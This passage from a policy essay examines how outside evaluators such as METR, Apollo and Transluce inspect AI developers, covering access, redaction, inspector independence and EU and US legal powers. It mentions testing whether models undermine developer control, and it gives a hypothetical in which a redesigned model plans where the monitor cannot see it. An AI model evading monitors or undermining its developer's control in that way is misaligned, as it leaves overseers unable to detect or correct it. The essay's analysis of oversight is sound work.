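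METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with separate jobs:

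- Apollo Research, which studies scheming, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. A broader check of OpenAI's monitors depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
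- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's arrangement differs from the others in that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length on thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps fix a training run, it will also be poorly placed to give the public a neutral assessment of that run.

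METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and will have access to samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR might never see misbehaviour that occurred in other runs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

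The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, privileged material and, usually, architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
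| Contact with staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a further eight or so intended for early 2027 |
| Redaction | Only narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
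| Publication | No veto; METR may criticise redactions | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's terms give OpenAI the widest power to redact, because almost everything an inspector learns is non-public. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter even more. An internal research model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and under these terms Transluce couldn't publish any results about a model like that. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but it is part of OpenAI's foundation and isn't a regulator.

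OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In security research, this usually means that someone who finds a flaw waits before publishing it so that the owner can fix it. A few weeks' delay does little harm if OpenAI uses the time to fix a monitor, but more if it releases the model in the meantime, because customers and regulators would have wanted the finding beforehand.

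### When an employee tells the inspector something

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in September, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs or ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

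The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's faulty memory or a misunderstood remark. It works well when good records exist, but interviews are most useful for learning what the records leave out, which is also the hardest to establish independently. OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and it might easily guess who, since it selected the people Apollo could meet.

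Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo directly, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee in that position who wanted to point out a missing set of logs would have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, some other employees may now be nervous and decide it is safest to say little to evaluators.

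### Is this "employee-like access"?

OpenAI's November terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

METR had said in October that inspectors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions. The limits on contact with staff fall well short of that standard. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. An inspector reading Slack might learn that engineers had worried about a problem for a month before anyone formally reported it.

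Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can offer each assessor different terms and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The dismissed researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's commitment, but getting no good answer.

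Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects as useful work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. But he points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an overseer would probably ask about first.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* partly supports this, quoting OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Few outsiders had seen any of these a year earlier.

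The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, which Transluce will use to document its own. A month earlier, Anthropic gave METR much wider access without waiting for an industry standard. OpenAI could fairly respond that Anthropic has done this for only one organisation, and that SecureBio still needs approval to publish.

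The limits affect Apollo's ability to confirm a claim more than its ability to disprove one. For example, Apollo will test the claim that models haven't attempted to undermine their developer during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this, but finding none would prove little beyond the agreed scope, as with any narrow inspection. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo secured the right to explain such limits publicly, so readers will know how far to rely on a clean result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot.

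### Why developers want limits

Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because the same few evaluators work for all of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Even an honest researcher who has seen how one company solved a problem may find it hard not to hint at the solution when another company struggles with it.

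Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a nonprofit that keeps notes on several developers' security might attract a foreign intelligence service, and its defences are unlikely to be as strong as those of the companies it visits.

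The damage from leaked model weights can be permanent, because a developer can't recall copies or switch off those running on someone else's machines. Publishing a weakness in a monitor before the developer has fixed it could also help an attacker.

Weights and ideas need different protection, though. The weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, so an inspector can't memorise them and would have to copy the file. An idea for making training cheaper might take two sentences to explain, and anyone who understands it can remember it after leaving. Locked-down computers therefore protect weights well but do little to protect ideas. To protect ideas, developers have to rely on contracts, restrictions on future work, and secrecy.

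### What each safeguard costs the inspector

**Company devices.** A developer can lend the inspector a laptop that blocks copying and records what the user does. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the OpenAI devices they used "never left the premises". This arrangement makes theft harder, but inspectors can't work on the evidence in the evening or bring in their own software without permission. Transluce negotiated the right to use some of its own tools.

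The recordings, like those of an AI assistant on the company's servers, could also reveal where the inquiry is heading. To prevent this, a third party could hold the recordings and open them only if there is reason to suspect a leak.

**Escorts and observers.** OpenAI's staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site. In the October talks, the companies and evaluators also discussed having employees watch embedded teams. An escort can keep visitors out of rooms that contain unrelated secrets. But interviewees are less candid when an escort sits in, just as they would be with a manager, and an observer who sees the inspector open a log could warn the team responsible for it. A security guard who waits outside the interview room would cause fewer problems than an observer from the team under inspection.

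A **clean room** is a secure workspace where people can examine sensitive material but can't take anything out until someone has checked it. OpenAI's protocols call for a secure on-site environment. If the room has no internet connection, the inspector can't look up a technical term, show a puzzling result to a specialist elsewhere, or use an outside AI model to read transcripts. The checks can also slow the inspection. If the developer needs a day to clear each set of notes, and the inspector has to send five sets to an outside specialist one after another, the checks use up a third of a 15-day visit. Agreeing beforehand that the developer will clear routine material within an hour or two would avoid most of this delay.

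**Cooling-off periods and exclusivity.** A cooling-off period bars someone from certain work for a time after an assessment. OpenAI's protocols include such periods, and the October talks covered a ban on working inside two developers at once. These rules protect ideas better than laptop controls do. But qualified inspectors are scarce, and if each of the six companies that signed the White House document hosted six inspectors exclusively, they would need 36 inspectors in total.

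A long ban would also reduce how much each inspector learns. A specialist who did four-month assessments without a break could complete nine in three years. If each assessment were followed by a twelve-month ban on visiting a rival, the same person could assess only three different developers in that time. Inspectors who have seen several companies' monitoring systems can recognise an unusually weak one, so an overseer would lose some of that ability as well as the inspectors' working time.

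An evaluator can also limit which of its own staff see a developer's information. Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This lets METR work with competing developers without every employee knowing all their secrets, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from checking the embedded team's findings. If the team discovered a flaw that probably existed at OpenAI too, the separation might stop it from telling METR colleagues who work with OpenAI. METR could give one senior reviewer access to both teams' findings, although that person would then be a more valuable target.

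Each of these measures is easier to justify for some questions than for others. An inspector who needs to run experiments on unreleased weights should expect to work in a locked room. But asking ten engineers whether they respond to alarms wouldn't reveal much about the weights, and an escort would do more harm than good.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Security measures can't resolve every conflict, because the information a developer most wants to hide from competitors may also reveal a risk. Reuters reports that this overlap has already caused arguments and redactions.

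Suppose a developer redesigns its model to plan in numbers that pass from one step to the next, instead of in written notes. The new model costs a third less to run, and no competitor knows how the design works. But the developer checks for bad intentions by monitoring the notes. An inspector gives both models the same 1,000 tasks that require planning. The old model writes down a plan in 900 of them, and the new one in only 200.

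If the architecture is off limits, the inspector can report the drop but can't explain it. The new model may be so capable that it barely needs to plan these tasks, or it may plan as much as ever where the monitor can't detect it. Details of the architecture would help determine which is true, and would also show that rewriting the monitor's instructions is unlikely to fix the problem.

Once the inspector knows the design, the report could describe it in three ways:

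- A full account explains how the model passes its plans along in numbers. The overseer can judge the risk, but competitors can copy the design.
- A partial account explains that a design change moved most planning out of the written notes, and that the monitor sees a written plan in only 20% of tasks, down from 90%. The overseer knows enough to act. Competitors learn that such a design is possible, which has some value, but not how to build it.
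- A minimal account mentions only that monitoring has become "less effective". This gives competitors almost nothing, but the overseer can't tell whether the problem is trivial or urgent.

The partial account is the best one to publish, and the overseer could receive the full one in confidence. But the inspector has to see the design before writing either. Limits on access therefore do more damage than limits on publication. If a developer withholds evidence, outsiders may never know there was anything to find, whereas an inspector whose finding is redacted still knows about it and may be able to object.

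### Who checks the redactions?

The AI companies' terms usually let the developer decide what to remove, whereas in a patent case a judge reads the disputed passages and decides. The evaluator can at most complain, which is useful only if readers can tell what kind of information is missing and whether it mattered.

In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) discussed five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, though METR pointed out that one of those was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", to which METR would have added operational security. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information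 in one of them.

METR's report on the four companies offers only the same kind of general assurance about redactions as the Hugging Face report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

The summer test of OpenAI's monitors had the most restrictive terms of the three. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. The researchers could not disclose any redactions independently. They said they expected more transparency in future. The November agreements allow Apollo and Transluce to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions.

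Apollo can warn that a redaction matters, but the warning doesn't give a regulator the missing information. If OpenAI removes the name of an unmonitored system, for example, a regulator can't order anyone to monitor it because it can't identify the system. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee a complete report and the public a redacted one. A regulator could similarly require a complete copy, with legal penalties for any official who leaked it.

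## Who should appoint and pay the expert, and can a company be made to admit one?

Bad news can be missing from a report even if nothing was redacted, because an inspector whom the developer chose, or who hopes to be invited back, may leave it out. The best evidence on how often inspectors do this, and on how to prevent it, comes from factories in western India.

### An experiment with 473 factories

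The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditors, who visit three times, measure pollutants in its air and water, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would be more honest if the factory neither chose nor paid them.

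The existing system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. The system still worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

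With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
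4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without standing out. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and comparing each firm's audits under the two sets gave the same result, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

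The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories reduced pollution the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders and could have a factory's electricity cut off. Without enforcement, honest reports might have changed little.

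Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the rules depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take money on the side, and an auditor who faces backchecks but depends on factories for work can still profit from a reputation for leniency.

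### What a single AI inspector could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The overseer could set a flat fee before the visit and pay it from a fund that every large developer contributes to. At $60,000 per inspection, four visits a year to each of the six companies that signed the White House document would cost $1.44 million, or $240,000 per company. That is less than 0.05% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois will require audits. The fund should also cover the extra cost of computing, because free credits from the developer are a form of support too.

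The overseer could also assign experts at random, even if each visit involves only one. It would keep a list of qualified people, remove anyone with a conflict of interest and draw a name. The list must be fairly long, because with only three names, each expert can expect to meet the same developers again and again.

A backcheck requires a second expert, but only briefly. Suppose an inspector runs 30 tests and softens the results of five. If a second expert repeats six of the 30, chosen at random, there is a 70% chance that they include at least one of the five. The Gujarat engineers typically came ten days after the auditor and could measure the same chimney. An AI developer might have replaced the model by then, so until the backcheck was over, it would have to preserve the version and the logs that the inspector examined.

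Paying experts for accuracy would be risky because two AI experts can honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Paying them to agree would encourage both to write whatever they expect the other to write. In Gujarat, the auditors and the people who checked their work measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large and repeated gap between their readings pointed to bad reporting.

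### Who chooses and pays the evaluators now?

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* worry about how this affects the evaluators' independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, although the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days.

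A developer can influence evaluators without paying them. METR takes donations and refuses fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. METR has disclosed that this benefit and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR also acknowledged that fear of discouraging future invitations affected how it drafted its report. Refusing fees avoids the financial dependence that Gujarat's auditors had on factories, but METR still depends on developers for access.

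METR can still publish awkward findings. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress while METR was doing the research. But this wasn't a hard test of METR's independence, because Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give, and one of the company's founders said many of the conclusions matched his own.

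Commercial evaluators can have other reasons to go easy on a developer. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work going to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Anthropic has since said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may well meet that standard even though it could lose a valuable partnership.

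Donations also create ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. He also describes people moving between evaluators, their donors and AI companies. A developer's evaluators may therefore share the same donors, friends and blind spots. These ties don't prove that any evaluation was biased, and an overseer that excluded everyone who had them would have few experts left.

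*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the conflict-of-interest questions in AEF-1. One asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare relevant interests from the previous 48 months. Citing METR's disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job there, but the answer to the question about simultaneous work was still "No".

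AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar an evaluator that a competitor controls. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic has kept its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify Goodfire for that alone. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over that work. Even so, OpenAI could reasonably worry about its secrets, and an overseer could worry that a rival's investment might make the evaluator too harsh.

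Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, since evaluators have no settled business model. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists their funding among the questions that the companies' promises leave open. A shared fund would help. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into one, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, except that the factories there had no say over who received the money. If an industry body decided which evaluators to fund, a critical evaluator could lose the support of every developer at once.

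### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist. Several others work for organisations that might do the evaluations, so they have an interest in the terms as well as experience of them. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

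1. Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, and have no other significant business with it. The evaluator discloses and reduces possible conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak promptly and freely to the company's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
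4. The developer can't punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, including by suing them. Their funding continues even if the findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The first condition would probably exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, if their partnership counts as significant. The fourth comes closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested, because it is meant to separate an evaluator's income from its findings. But under the letter's conditions, developers would still select their evaluators. A developer could decline, without giving a reason, to invite back an evaluator that had guaranteed funding and full editorial control.

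### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to evaluators may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's inquiry, and asked to see their messages to him. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging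 app. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never gives confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it strongly agrees with the safety recommendations the three made afterwards. It told the Journal that staff weren't allowed to use Signal for this purpose, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI also referred to a breach of trust that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

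All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they believe the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them were pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

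An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off. That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid that the company will search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. That fear could do damage even if OpenAI was entirely in the right.

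Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. An overseer that appoints an expert could set such rules itself. The rules would let staff answer any question relevant to the inspection through a channel the overseer controls, and bar the developer from punishing honest answers given there. The developer could still dismiss someone for leaking to a journalist or a rival, and would benefit from a clear distinction between such leaks and talking to the inspector.

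### Five possible appointers

A **developer** can appoint an expert faster than anyone else. It knows which skills the job requires, and its staff may cooperate more readily with someone they invited. Every visit to Anthropic and OpenAI so far has begun this way. The main argument against it is the Gujarat result, in which auditors chosen by the factories often gave false passes. AI evaluators may have higher standards than those auditors, but an overseer cannot know how much higher.

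A **regulator** doesn't depend on the developer for business and can hold every company to the same standard. But it may not know enough to choose a good expert, and it answers to politicians who may not want any inspections. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a regulator under a like-minded government might send few experts, or only lenient ones. Drawing experts at random from a public list would make favouritism harder, but it can't force a reluctant regulator to start an inspection.

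A **court** hears objections from both sides and has long experience of protecting trade secrets. But it usually can't act without a dispute, and it works slowly. A developer may have overwritten the logs by the time it has appealed. Courts are therefore better suited to settling contested facts than to routine checks. A judge could also decide quickly whether a developer has good grounds to reject a regulator's choice of expert.

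An **insurer** loses money when its customer has an accident, so it wants to know how risky the customer is. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 19th century. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for inspections that would prevent the rest. It may also keep its findings private. And it might not necessarily bring in new people, since a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sits on METR's board.

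An **international body** could produce reports that rival governments both believe. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do this for nuclear material, although a country can refuse particular inspectors. AI has no equivalent, and creating one would take a treaty. The American government would also be reluctant to give foreign specialists access to the weights of a leading American model, because weights, unlike uranium, are easy to copy.

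For routine inspections, the arrangement closest to what worked in Gujarat is for a regulator to draw experts at random and for a central fund to pay them. The developer should be able to object to an expert, because the regulator might pick someone who recently worked for a competitor. But the developer should have to give a reason, and someone else should judge whether that reason is valid. If it could reject any number of experts without explanation, it would in effect be choosing its own expert again.

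### What the European Union can compel

A developer can turn away an expert who has no legal power behind the visit. Article 92 of the AI Act is the strongest such power that now applies to leading AI models. It forms part of a longer procedure:

1. The Commission's AI Office asks the developer for documents and information. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
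2. If the answers fall short, or to investigate a systemic risk (one from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market), the Office can evaluate the model. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel may prompt such an investigation. In both cases the Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
3. The Commission requests access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code and, under the detailed rules, its weights. It must state the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fine for refusing.
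4. The Office or the Commission's appointed experts carry out the evaluation.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

Refusing access can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros. That is hundreds of times the fine for a first violation in Illinois, and large enough to influence whether a developer cooperates. A developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

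These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The AI Office's requests for information that month were only the first of the five steps. As far as is publicly known, no developer has yet had to give an expert access to a model under Article 92.

The power still has gaps. Article 92 itself gives an expert access to a model but not the right to enter the developer's offices, which the Commission's competition inspectors have. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The check on an expert's past contracts need only go back 12 months, compared with the four years that *PNAS* asks its authors to cover, so it could also miss conflicts of interest.

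European and foreign developers also hire their own evaluators under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how independent and well qualified those evaluators should be. The answers could improve these evaluations, but developers would still choose the evaluators.

### Promises and proposals in the United States

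The American government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC reported soon afterwards that nobody had settled who would pay the outside reviewers, how much they would see or to whom they would report.

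Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm it already does business with.

Voluntary arrangements do have the advantage of speed. Anthropic began opening its systems to METR within five weeks of chief executive Dario Amodei's September promise. A law requiring inspections would have taken far longer to pass.

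But a company's promise to admit an expert is weakest when it has the most to hide, because it is then most tempted to refuse. Relying on promises also puts open companies at a disadvantage. If one developer admits an expert who finds a serious flaw, and its rivals admit nobody, the public will hear only about the first company's flaw, and customers might conclude that the rivals are safer. A legal duty to admit experts would apply to all of them and remove that disadvantage.

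Amodei has since called for such a duty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training runs, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei heads a company that would have to obey these rules and would also gain if they slowed its competitors, so lawmakers would do well to write the details themselves.

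Congress has not enacted such a law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first. Any later bill will have to specify who picks the expert and whether the developer must admit the expert. Gujarat's High Court made environmental audits compulsory in 1996 but let each factory hire its own auditor, and 13 years later Duflo and colleagues found false passes in these compulsory audits.
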